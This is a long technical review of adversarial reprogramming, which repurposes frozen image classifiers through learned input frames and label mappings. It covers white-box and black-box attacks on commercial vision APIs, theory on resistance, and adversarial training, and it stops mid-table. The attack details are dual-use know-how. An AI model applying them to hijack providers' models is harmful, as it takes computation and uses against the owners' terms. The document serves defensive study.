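# Defences against adversarial reprogramming of neural networks: what has been tried and how well it has held up

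## What is adversarial reprogramming, and what counts as stopping it?

Adversarial reprogramming is an attack that makes a trained neural network do a task its owner never intended, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. The attacker alters only the inputs and chooses how to interpret the outputs. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, working at Google Brain, introduced the attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and made them count squares, read handwritten digits and sort small pictures into ten new categories.

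In this report, the target model is the network under attack. The original task is the one its owner trained it for, and the attacker's task is the one the attacker wants it to do instead. To repurpose the model, the attacker needs an adversarial program, which is a single learned change applied to every input, and a label mapping, which is a rule for converting the model's outputs into answers for the attacker's task.

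### How the attack works

Suppose the target model accepts images of n × n pixels in three colour channels, and the attacker's own images are smaller. The attacker places each small image in the middle of an empty canvas of full size, X̃, and fills the border with the program:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is an array of n × n × 3 numbers that the attacker has to learn. M is a mask that is 0 where the small image sits and 1 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask keeps the program off the small image. The attack does not need the mask, but Elsayed and colleagues used it to make the pictures easier to interpret. The function tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, which these models use for pixel values. The target model then receives the sum, X_adv = X̃ + P.

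An ImageNet classifier can only answer with ImageNet categories, so the attacker decides beforehand which category will stand for which answer. Write h(y) for the category, or set of categories, that stands for the answer y. Learning the program means finding the W that minimises, over the attacker's labelled examples,

−log Pr(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The first term shrinks as the target model assigns more probability to the category that stands for the right answer. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large entries in W, which makes it harder for the program to fit only the training examples. The attacker lowers the loss by computing the input gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and adjusting W accordingly, many thousands of times.

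Making the program takes a lot of computing. Elsayed and colleagues ran 60,000 training steps per ordinary model on four to eight graphics processors for the digit task, and 300,000 steps on six for the small colour pictures. Using the finished program takes the attacker much less computing, because the target model does nearly all of it. The attacker adds the stored frame to a new image, submits it, and looks up what the returned category stands for.

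Counting squares is the simplest example of the procedure. Each image measures 36 × 36 pixels and contains between one and ten white squares with black edges, each 9 × 9 pixels, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. The attacker puts the image in the centre of a 299 × 299 frame and can adjust the 264,315 numbers that make up the rest of the frame. The first ten ImageNet categories stand for the counts, so "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten. The attack works even though the categories don't resemble the counts. On 100,000 new images, the reprogrammed models gave the right count between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time.

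The same recipe worked on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. These are the accuracies on images that played no part in learning the program:

| Target model | Counting squares | MNIST | MNIST, pixels shuffled | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 97.09% | 69.11% |
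| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 97.15% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 96.83% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 96.91% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 97.17% | 58.58% |

The column of shuffled digits matters most for anyone planning a defence. Here the pixels of every digit went through one fixed scramble, so that nothing in the image looked like a digit or like any photograph, and the accuracy hardly moved. An owner therefore can't count on safety because the attacker's data look nothing like the model's own. (Networks with random, untrained weights were mostly much harder to reprogram in the same experiments, so training does matter somehow.)

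The attacker's choice of task is still limited in the standard setting, according to *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022), an overview of the technique. The new data can have no more input dimensions than the original data, and the new task can have no more classes than the original one, so a model is reprogrammed from a complex task to a simpler one.

### Why a constant frame can change what a network computes

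The frame is identical for every image, so it carries no information about how many squares a particular image contains. It can only help if the target model handles the small image differently because the frame is there. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a purely linear model could never do this. Let the input be the attacker's data x̃ and the program θ, joined into one long vector, and split the model's weights to match, into v₁ for the data and v₂ for the program. The output is

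v₁ᵀx̃ + v₂ᵀθ

The program adds a constant to the output, so the outputs for any two images differ by v₁ᵀ(x̃₁ − x̃₂), which does not depend on θ. The attacker can push the model towards always answering "ostrich", or away from it, but cannot change which features of the image count towards the answer.

A single nonlinear unit is enough for a constant to change how a network responds to the data. The most common kind, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit computes max(0, x + θ), where θ is a constant and x comes from the image and lies between 0 and 3, then with θ = 0 the output equals x. With θ = −2 the output is zero until x exceeds 2, and with θ = −5 it is always zero. A deep network has many such units for a frame to act on. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) uses the same principle in a proof about small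 two-layer networks, where the program adds a negative offset to every unit that hinders the attacker's task and leaves the helpful units unchanged.

So adversarial reprogramming depends on the network's nonlinearity, which an owner can hardly remove because classifying photographs depends on it too. This dependence also separates reprogramming from older attacks, for which a linear approximation of the network is often good enough.

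### How it differs from an attack that causes errors

Most research on attacking neural networks concerns misclassification attacks, in which a small change to one input, often too small to notice, makes the model give a wrong answer. A common example is a sticker that makes a self-driving car react to a stop sign that isn't there. Nearly all the defences in the literature are designed for misclassification attacks, and reprogramming differs from these attacks in ways that affect whether the same defences work against it.

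A single adversarial program has to work for every input. Misclassification attacks called universal perturbations also have this property, but Englert and Lazić note that they aim to make the network misclassify natural images with high probability, whereas a program has to make it perform a whole task correctly. This is harder to achieve with a fixed pattern. Because the same program works for every input, the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer for a new image in advance, which is why the program is useful to them.

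Reprogramming can also use larger changes than a misclassification attack, which normally has to be small because the altered image must still pass for the original. In reprogramming, the attacker owns the images and nobody else needs to recognise them, so the frame can use the full range of pixel values. (It can also be small or hidden, though this somewhat reduces accuracy.) A guarantee that a model's answer won't change under tiny perturbations therefore barely applies to a border that covers most of the picture. In the 2018 paper's one test of this kind, an Inception V3 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed images, was about as easy to reprogram as the ordinary one, which is consistent with this.

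Reprogramming also differs from misclassification attacks in its goal, because the attacker needs correct answers repeatedly, whereas someone who wants a misclassification may need only one error. This means a defender can disrupt reprogramming by making the network's answers less reliable. If a defence spoils a third of the answers at random, an attacker who wants a misclassification and can try again may still succeed, but a paid digit-reading service that relies on a reprogrammed network would probably fail.

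Elsayed and colleagues compare adversarial reprogramming to parasitic computing, in which someone exploits a network protocol to make other people's machines solve a problem, and to "weird machines", in which a crafted input makes a computer run arbitrary code. In reprogramming, however, the attacker can use only the neural network's own computation and gains no access to the computer running it.

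### What the attacker has to know

The 2018 attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knew the target model's weights and could compute the input gradient exactly. Someone who has downloaded a model has this access, but someone who uses one over the internet usually does not. Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) remark in *Repromia* that commercial services seldom give it. Their customers are black-box users, who can send an input and read the answer.

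For a while, needing access to the model's weights looked like a serious obstacle. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed it by estimating the gradient from repeated queries. They reprogrammed ResNet 50, an ImageNet classifier, to tell people with autism spectrum disorder from people without it, using images of how activity in different brain regions correlates. Accuracy was slightly lower with queries alone (70.33%) than with full access to the weights (72.99%).

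They then turned to commercial services. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, offered a moderation model that flags gore, drugs and nudity. After 23,800 queries, costing $23.04, it sorted the brain images with 67.32% accuracy. A traffic-sign classifier built with Microsoft's Custom Vision service took 10,230 queries, costing $20.46. The paper gives its accuracy as 67.80% in a table and 69.15% in the text, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

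A defence that works against black-box attackers may give no protection against an attacker who has the model's weights, so every result should be reported with the type of attacker tested. Summaries can easily lose this distinction. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on a different black-box attack, still describes access to weights or gradients as the typical assumption in reprogramming, although Tsai and colleagues had reprogrammed models without either six years earlier.

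### Stolen computation, forbidden uses and ordinary ones

Elsayed and colleagues name theft of computing power as the most direct harm. For example, an attacker could reprogram a cloud photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups, and then open spam accounts in bulk. Another major danger they name is that an attacker could use a provider's model for something the provider's code of ethics forbids. They also mention assistants being turned into spies or spam bots. These scenarios are all hypothetical. The experiments in the 2018 paper involve squares, digits and small photographs, and do not include solving CAPTCHAs.

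Ordinary programmers can carry out the attack. Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer-security blog, quotes the inventors' claim during peer review that "one can perform this attack with ease". It adds that the inventors did not release their own code, but several implementations are available on GitHub.

Theft of computation seems less alarming when customers pay per query. At the prices Tsai and colleagues report, the attacker pays Clarifai about a tenth of a cent, or Microsoft about a fifth of a cent, for every image, both while developing the program and when using it. The provider is paid its own price for the computing but loses control over how it is used. "Theft" is a better description when the service is free or charges a flat fee.

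Researchers also use the technique, under the name model reprogramming, for transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for a new task, especially when they have few examples of their own. Chen lists more than a dozen such projects, including work on protein sequences, speech and financial transactions, and calls the accuracy of the original 2018 demonstrations "mediocre" compared with later results. In one project, a speech model reprogrammed to classify series of measurements over time matched or beat the best earlier method on 19 of 30 datasets. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, conjecture that reprogramming does well with little data because training a program means learning far fewer numbers than training a full network.

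By 2025, some researchers had adopted the vulnerability as a design principle. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) groups reprogramming with language-model prompting as ways to adapt a frozen model through its inputs and outputs. Reprogramming also has security uses. Huang and colleagues use it to help with privacy audits by testing whether particular records were in a model's training data, and *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes it as a way for an owner to spoil stolen copies of a graph neural network.

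The details vary between uses. Tsai and colleagues train with a different loss from the one used in 2018, Huang and colleagues look for the input change that best separates training records from others, and some work on language models inserts learned tokens where the original attack has a frame. Like the attack, they all keep the model frozen and steer it with a learned change to its inputs. This works equally well for authorised and unauthorised users. For Chen, reprogramming is adversarial because someone repurposes a model without the provider's notice, which makes misuse a matter of permission. In the Clarifai experiment, researchers who paid for each query used a moderation model to answer a medical question. Whether a provider should want to block that depends on its terms and its liabilities, and cannot be decided by inspecting the images. A defence that works will also shut out customers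 who are entitled to adapt the model, unless the provider gives them another way to do it.

### Measuring a defence

The obvious measure of a defence is reprogramming accuracy, the share of correct answers on the attacker's task. A defence should lower it towards chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes and 50% for two. On a two-class task, a 15-point drop from 70% to 55% therefore removes three quarters of the attack's advantage over chance.

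The figure also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether their lower CIFAR-10 results came from a limit on what any frame can do or from the difficulty of finding a good one. The same uncertainty applies to each defence, because one that only makes a working program harder to find may still fail against an attacker who searches longer or adapts the method to the defence.

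Clean accuracy is the protected model's accuracy on its original task with ordinary inputs. For the six ImageNet models in the table above, it ranges from 75.6% to 80.4%. It is needed alongside the first measure because a model that gives the same answer to every input is immune to reprogramming but useless. Few providers would adopt a defence that lowers their customers' accuracy by ten percentage points to prevent misuse that may never happen.

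The attacker's effort is harder to put in one number, since it includes queries, money, labelled examples, computing time and user accounts. It matters most when the defender can't prevent the attack and can only make it more difficult. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, judge their defence by this effort. The defence blocks an account when its queries look too much alike, so the attacker has to keep opening new ones. Learning the program may take tens of thousands of queries, while using it takes one per image, so a defence that only obstructs the learning does not stop a program that already works.

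All three measures ignore the attacker's alternatives. The useful baseline is the accuracy the attacker could reach without the provider's model, and the choice of baseline changes the verdict considerably. Tsai and colleagues give figures for ResNet 50 on three medical tasks: classifying the autism images, grading eye damage from diabetes, and sorting skin lesions.

| Method | Autism | Diabetic eye disease | Skin lesions |
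|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 trained from scratch | 51.55% | 73.44% | 72.10% |
| ResNet 50 fine-tuned (weights adjusted to the new task) | 52.88% | 76.63% | 76.90% |
| ResNet 50 reprogrammed, black-box | 70.33% | 79.33% | 81.71% |
| Best specialised method cited | 69.40% | 81.36% | 78.65% |

Reprogramming beats training from scratch by roughly 19, 6 and 10 points. But a network as large as ResNet 50 is a poor choice for someone with about a thousand brain scans, so a sensible attacker would use a method made for the problem. Reprogramming's gains over the best of these specialised methods are 0.9, −2.0 and 3.1 points. The 0.9-point gain amounts to about ten people out of 1,034, which chance could easily produce. The comparison is rough because the specialised methods had advantages of their own, such as extra training images made by altering the originals. Still, this evidence suggests that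 the target model gave the attacker little advantage over published methods.

Digits are a more extreme case. A small convolutional network, the standard kind for images, trains on a laptop in minutes and classifies more than 99% of MNIST correctly, which beats every reprogrammed model in the 2018 paper. Even on CIFAR-10, the inventors of reprogramming found that it performed about as well as a typical fully connected network, a design that is not especially good at images. A defence that cuts reprogramming accuracy on MNIST from 97% to 90%, or even to 10%, therefore takes away nothing the attacker needed. On the autism task, however, a fall from 70% to 60% would put reprogramming well below the alternative and remove most reasons to attempt it.

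Elsayed and colleagues took the weights of their trained targets from a free library. Anyone can do the same and reprogram the copy at home with exact gradients, for the cost of some electricity and without a provider who might object. A provider therefore has something to protect mainly when its model was trained on data outsiders can't get, when it performs much better than free models, or when the service gives away computing. Reprogramming a standard ImageNet classifier to classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 images meets none of these conditions. Such experiments are convenient for checking whether a defence interferes with reprogramming at all, but they are weak evidence of whether an attacker with a real purpose would give up.

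## Why are some networks hard to reprogram even without a defence?

Some undefended networks are harder to reprogram than others. If researchers understood why, owners could perhaps build models that resist reprogramming from the start.

The first clue came in 2018, when Elsayed and colleagues attacked six architectures, both with weights trained on ImageNet and with random weights. Once reprogrammed, the trained networks classified MNIST digits with about 95% to 98% accuracy. Five of the untrained networks reached only 10.3% to 45.4% (random guessing would give 10%). The sixth, a ResNet V2 50, reached 93.25%, close to the accuracy of its trained counterpart.

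Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters for reprogramming. One network complicates this conclusion, because it did nearly as well without being trained on any photographs. They also suggested a more mundane explanation, that the random weights were badly scaled. As with their CIFAR-10 results, they could not tell whether good programs did not exist or were just hard to find.

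### One program for every image

In their 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues start from the fact that a single program has to suit all of the attacker's images. Suppose the attacker has n images and begins with a blank program. For image i, let gᵢ be the input gradient over the pixels the attacker may change. If the program δ is small enough for a linear approximation, the average loss is

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δᵀg, where g = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

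Each entry of δ must lie between −1 and 1. The attacker therefore does best by setting every entry to −1 where g is positive and to +1 where it is negative, which lowers the loss by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. So the attack should work better when the average gradient is large. That happens when the images "agree" on how each pixel should change, and when there are more pixels to change. To measure the agreement, Zheng and colleagues define gradient alignment as

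r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

which runs from 0 to 1. Take two images and two adjustable pixels:

| Gradient of image 1 | Gradient of image 2 | Average | r | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.5, −1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| (2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, darkening the first pixel and brightening the second lowers the loss on both images, so one program works for both. In the bottom row, any small change that lowers the loss on one image raises it equally on the other, so no small program lowers the average loss.

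For r to equal 1, the gradients only need to have no opposite signs at any pixel, so they can point in different directions, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. The paper claims that gradients at right angles are enough, but this is wrong in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but r is 0.5. The paper also says alignment should rise with the number of pixels. But for independent random gradients centred on zero, r shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of images the attacker uses, whatever the number of pixels. Having many pixels therefore doesn't align the gradients by itself.

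### Where reprogramming failed

Zheng and colleagues tried 14 combinations of network, original task and attacker's task. They used two well-known image architectures, AlexNet and EfficientNet, and a small convolutional network called CWNet. The tasks included MNIST and ten handwritten Chinese digits. For each combination they learned a frame from 5,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. These are nine of the results:

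| Original task → attacker's task | Network | Reprogramming accuracy | r before the attack | r after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet → MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST → Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| MNIST → Chinese digits | CWNet | 45.3% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
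| Chinese digits → MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Chinese digits → MNIST | CWNet | 19.1% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| Untrained → MNIST | AlexNet | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Untrained → MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The attack almost completely failed to convert a network that reads Chinese digits into one that reads Arabic digits, so similarity between the tasks evidently doesn't help much. It worked best on large networks that had been trained on a large, varied dataset and were repurposed for a simple task. It reached 90% on MNIST with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but only 22% with the same architecture trained on Chinese digits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a big network trained on a small, simple dataset still learns only a simple function, which leaves the attacker little to exploit.

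Gradient alignment after the attack correlates with accuracy at 0.98. Alignment before the attack has no statistically significant correlation with accuracy, mostly because of the two networks trained on Chinese digits. The attack failed on both, even though their gradients were almost perfectly aligned at the start. Zheng and colleagues point out that before the attack, a network tends to put all the blank-framed images into one or a few classes. The gradients probably agreed because they all led away from the same wrong answer. Following them would only change which answer the network gives for every image, much as a program does in a purely linear model.

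Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after the attack is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it for prediction. This is a serious problem for defenders, because they must carry out the attack to compute the useful version of r, and by then they already know the reprogramming accuracy.

The size of the program mattered less than the linear formula suggests. Zheng and colleagues shrank the framed image from 224 to 64 pixels across, which left about one fifteenth as many adjustable pixels around the 28 × 28 digit. AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST fell from 90.1% to 76.5% and EfficientNet's from 90.6% to 70.6%. The researchers call the role of size much more marginal than that of alignment. The linear formula is only a rough guide here, because the attack depends on nonlinearity.

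### Why untrained networks failed in 2018

Englert and Lazić asked whether random weights really prevent reprogramming, and proved that in one simple setting they don't. Their network has d inputs and one layer of k ReLU units:

N(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁ᵀx) + … + aₖ max(0, wₖᵀx)

The entries of each wⱼ are random Gaussian numbers, each aⱼ is randomly +1/√k or −1/√k, and the network's answer is the sign of N(x). The attacker's task is to tell noisy copies of φ, a pattern of plus and minus signs, from noisy copies of its opposite, −φ. Noise flips each sign with probability ½ − τ, so with τ = 0.1 it flips 40% of them. This data model crudely imitates MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white.

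For any pattern, roughly half of the units push the output towards the right answer and half push it away. The program p switches off the unhelpful half with negative offsets. Unit j receives the offset wⱼᵀp, so choosing all the offsets means solving k equations in the d entries of p. The theorem assumes k ≤ d because a solution then exists with probability 1. As d grows, the expected reprogramming accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100%, provided the dataset's size and the task's difficulty don't grow too fast. Wider networks can handle noisier tasks.

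The proof shows that a program exists for an attacker who knows the weights, but not that following gradients will find it. The program in the proof covers the whole input instead of framing it. Englert and Lazić therefore also ran experiments on six image architectures with random weights.

All six networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the signals inside a network using a mean and a variance recorded during training. In an untrained network these default to 0 and 1, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 images of random noise through each network, let the layers record the means and variances, and then froze everything. The weights were still random, so the networks had learned nothing about photographs.

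They tried two ways of attaching the program. One used the original frame, and the other stretched the digit to full size and blended it into the program, with the digit contributing about 4.6% of each pixel's value. The table gives MNIST accuracies for networks with random weights, and its second column uses the digit size closest to the 2018 set-up.

| Architecture | Frame, 2018 | Frame, batch normalisation set | Blended, batch normalisation set |
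|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |
| ResNet 50 | not tested | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | not tested | 88.5% | 91.8% |

These results reverse most of the 2018 finding. Untrained networks can be reprogrammed, at least for easy tasks, and most of the earlier failures seem to have been a scaling problem, as Elsayed and colleagues had suspected. By contrast, the untrained EfficientNet in the 2021 experiments had the same accuracy before and after the attack (11.8%).

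It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from batch normalisation. Englert and Lazić report no comparison runs with the default settings. They also used a different optimiser from Zheng and colleagues and fewer training steps than the 2018 experiments. The shorter search may explain why ResNet V2 50 did worse with a frame than in 2018. Where the average accuracy varied widely between runs, some runs found a useful program and others did not. Each run used new random weights, so the failures could be due to either the search or the particular weights.

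Training still helps the attacker, since the trained networks tested in 2018 mostly did better than the untrained ones. Untrained networks fall further short of a usable classifier on harder tasks. With blending, five of the six reached only 43% to 63% accuracy on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. EfficientNet-B0 was generally the easiest of the six to reprogram and ResNet V2 152 the hardest, but Englert and Lazić leave open why. An owner gains little by choosing ResNet V2 152, because a version trained on ImageNet reached 95% accuracy when reprogrammed for MNIST in the 2018 experiments.

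### Can long training make a network resistant?

The other theorem by Englert and Lazić points in a more useful direction for defenders. It concerns the same small network, this time trained on a dataset with two classes that is orthogonally separable. This means that any two examples xᵢ and xⱼ satisfy

- xᵢᵀxⱼ > 0 if they belong to the same class
- xᵢᵀxⱼ ≤ 0 if they belong to different classes

Examples of the same class lie less than 90 degrees apart as seen from the origin, and examples of different classes lie at least 90 degrees apart. For instance, this condition holds when one class contains the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the other contains (−1, −1).

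The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps, an infinitely long training run, a standard loss (exponential or logistic) and two mild conditions on the starting weights. Under these assumptions, every hidden unit ends up either irrelevant or pointing in one of two directions, v₁ or v₋₁, one for each class. Each is the shortest vector whose product with every example of its class is at least 1. The trained network's answer depends only on which of max(0, v₁ᵀx) and max(0, v₋₁ᵀx) is larger. A program can add a constant to each product, but it can't make the network respond to anything else in the image.

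For the noisy-pattern task, this gives a limit on reprogramming accuracy. Let α be the angle between the pattern φ and the difference v₁ − v₋₁. If cos α is negative and the attacker keeps the labels as they are, then for any program

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ exp(−2dτ² cos² α)

With 784 inputs, τ = 0.1 and cos α = −0.5, the limit is 51%, which is practically guessing.

This limit is a weaker defence than it looks, because it applies only when the attacker's pattern points away from v₁ − v₋₁, and the attacker can remove that condition by swapping the two labels. Englert and Lazić say that choosing a different label mapping in advance doesn't solve the attacker's problem, but a real attacker knows the task before choosing the mapping. The same algebra suggests that reprogramming with swapped labels would work well at cos α = −0.5, because the network already separates the two patterns and only assigns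 them the opposite labels.

The limit is also of little use for unrelated tasks. In 784 dimensions, a random pattern is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a cosine of about ±0.04, for which the formula gives a limit of about 99%. Both weaknesses follow from the formula rather than from any experiment.

Real image datasets are also unlikely to be orthogonally separable. If pixels are brightness values from zero upwards, no pixel could be above zero in two images of different classes. Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 allows negative products, but then a dark and a bright photograph of the same kind of dog could easily break the rule that two images of one class have a positive product. The theorem covers two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Englert and Lazić describe longer training as a possible defence but leave testing it to future work.

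### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, find the earlier theory too constrained and too approximate. They treat the reprogrammed model as an extremely wide network, whose behaviour mathematicians can describe with a neural tangent kernel. This is a table recording, for each pair of the attacker's examples, how similarly the outputs respond when the attacker adjusts the program and the label mapping. If the responses are too similar, the attacker can't give the two examples different answers. The table's smallest eigenvalue, λ, measures how well the attacker can fit even the most awkward combination of labels. The average squared error on the attacker's training examples is at most

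σ/(σ + λ) × the average squared size of the labels

where σ is a fixed constant. With σ = 1, an eigenvalue of 9 guarantees an error of no more than 10% of that size, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 guarantees only 91%. A small λ does not prove that the attack will fail, since this is an upper limit. With further assumptions, Chung and colleagues connect λ to the corresponding eigenvalue for the original model, which they use to explain why better models are usually easier to repurpose. If they are right, a defence that lowers λ might also make the model worse at its proper task.

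*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies models that return only a label. It splits the attacker's unavoidable error into two parts. The first arises when the target model gives the same label to examples that need different answers, so no label mapping can separate them. The second arises when the attacker isn't free to choose the best mapping. The first could explain the failures with Chinese digits, where the networks sorted the new images into very few classes.

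Their experiment shows that random weights can still be an obstacle. They repurposed two networks trained on upright MNIST digits to tell odd from even on digits turned by 90 degrees. The attacker could only rotate the image and choose which labels meant "odd". The trained networks misclassified less than 1% of digits, while untrained ones misclassified 44% and 51%, close to guessing. This fits with the results of Englert and Lazić, because a rotation can't silence individual units as a freely chosen program can. The new task was also very close to the original one, so a trained network had already learned nearly everything it needed.

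### What an owner could do with this

These findings suggest that smaller inputs, less aligned gradients and longer training might make a model harder to reprogram. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Englert and Lazić built or tested a defence based on them, so what follows is inference.

A network that accepted only small images would leave less room for an adversarial program. The nearest evidence is the experiment with smaller frames, where the attacker still reached 71% to 77% on MNIST with images 64 pixels across. That experiment limited the size of the program but didn't change the network, so a network built for small images might behave differently. Clean accuracy would probably fall if the original task depends on fine detail. For a service that identifies bird species, that loss could easily outweigh the benefit.

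Reducing gradient alignment is harder, because the gradients depend on the attacker's images and label mapping, and the owner knows neither. Gradients could be poorly aligned on the owner's test images but well aligned on the attacker's brain scans. The owner could instead make all input gradients smaller. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues argue that the sensitivity to input changes that allows misclassification attacks also makes reprogramming possible, which would favour this approach. But r is a ratio, so halving every gradient leaves it unchanged. An attacker whose program may use the full range of pixel values can also often make up for a weaker response. The effect on clean accuracy would depend on how much sensitivity the original task needs.

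Longer training is the easiest change to try. In the theorem, the network ends up classifying its original training data perfectly, but on real data longer training takes more computing and can lead to overfitting. The trained ImageNet networks that attackers have reprogrammed had already been trained for a long time by ordinary standards, so a few extra passes over the data seem unlikely to be enough.

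A narrow original task may matter more than the length of training. The small network in the theorem keeps only two directions, and the networks trained on ten Chinese digits seem to have learned little that an attacker could use. An owner with a narrow task could therefore train a model for that task alone instead of adapting a large general one. This might reduce clean accuracy if the general model's broader knowledge was helping, as it often does when training data are scarce. Specialised models can still be reprogrammed, as Tsai and colleagues showed with a traffic-sign classifier.

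## Does adversarial training stop reprogramming?

Adversarial training is the best-known way to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Ye and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey that this sensitivity also makes reprogramming possible. If so, adversarial training should make reprogramming harder. Several groups have reprogrammed adversarially trained networks, which provides direct evidence, but most did so for reasons other than testing a defence. Every attacker who learned a program on these networks had white-box access.

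### What the training protects

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after the worst small change to each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + γ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, x is a training image, y is its correct label and γ is a change of size at most ε. The trainer approximates the inner maximum by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cutting back any change larger than ε, and repeating this several times. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The resulting network is fixed, unlike one with a stochastic defence, so an adversarial program that works once keeps working.

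The training protects images of the original task and their immediate surroundings, and the protection fades quickly with distance. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, measured this for XCiT-S12, an ImageNet classifier. The adversarially trained version classified 39.86% of photographs correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With 8 steps, it managed only 14.30%. (The ordinary version scored zero in both cases.)

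On the scale from −1 to 1, a change of 4 steps is about 0.03. An adversarial program can change a blank pixel by up to 1, about 32 times as much.

### The 2018 test

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an adversarially trained Inception V3 to classify MNIST digits. Its reprogramming accuracy was 97.52%, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary Inception V3, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set.

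They offer three explanations: reprogramming has a different goal from a misclassification attack, it can use larger changes, and the protection may not extend from the original data to the attacker's. All three are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them, and the test was an easy one for the attack. The network had been trained with an early form of adversarial training, from a 2017 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, that used single-step perturbations. Later robust models are usually trained against stronger, multi-step attacks. MNIST is also so easy that Englert and Lazić reached about 90% accuracy on it with several untrained networks. A defence could therefore remove much of what an attacker needs for harder tasks without affecting the MNIST result.

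### Stronger training against weak and strong attackers

Zhou and colleagues provide a much better test, although they weren't looking for a defence. They wanted reprogrammed models to withstand misclassification attacks, to help people who reprogram models legitimately. They reprogrammed both ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find out whether a robust target model helps.

Their terminology can be misleading here. Their "clean accuracy" is the reprogrammed model's accuracy on unaltered images of the new task, which this report calls reprogramming accuracy. They also report results for "VR using adversarial training", where the person reprogramming the model perturbs their own images while learning the program. This often lowers reprogramming accuracy, but a model's owner can't force an attacker to do it, so those results don't measure how well a defence works.

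The attackers differ in where they put the program and how they interpret the outputs. Some place the image inside a frame, as in 2018. Others enlarge it to full size and add the program to every pixel. For the label mapping, Zhou and colleagues compare several options, including these:

- **Random:** the attacker picks one ImageNet category for each answer before starting and never changes it.
- **Iterative:** the attacker rematches categories to answers during training, according to which categories the target model returns most often for each answer.
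- **Learned layer:** the attacker computes a score for each answer as a weighted sum of the scores for all 1,000 categories, and learns the weights along with the program.

For all of these mappings, the attacker computes Wz + b, where z is the list of 1,000 scores. In a one-to-one mapping, each row of W contains a single 1 and 999 zeros, and b is zero. In a learned layer, every entry is adjustable, which gives the attacker 10,010 extra numbers to learn for a task with ten answers. The layer runs on the attacker's computer and leaves the target model's weights unchanged.

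The table shows reprogramming accuracy for XCiT-S12. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary network and the second is for the adversarially trained one. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the traffic signs are German signs in 43 classes.

| Program | Label mapping | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Random | 68.49% → 35.70% | 22.27% → 2.28% | 44.11% → 10.22% |
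| Frame | Iterative | 72.98% → 40.93% | 38.54% → 11.02% | 47.54% → 15.83% |
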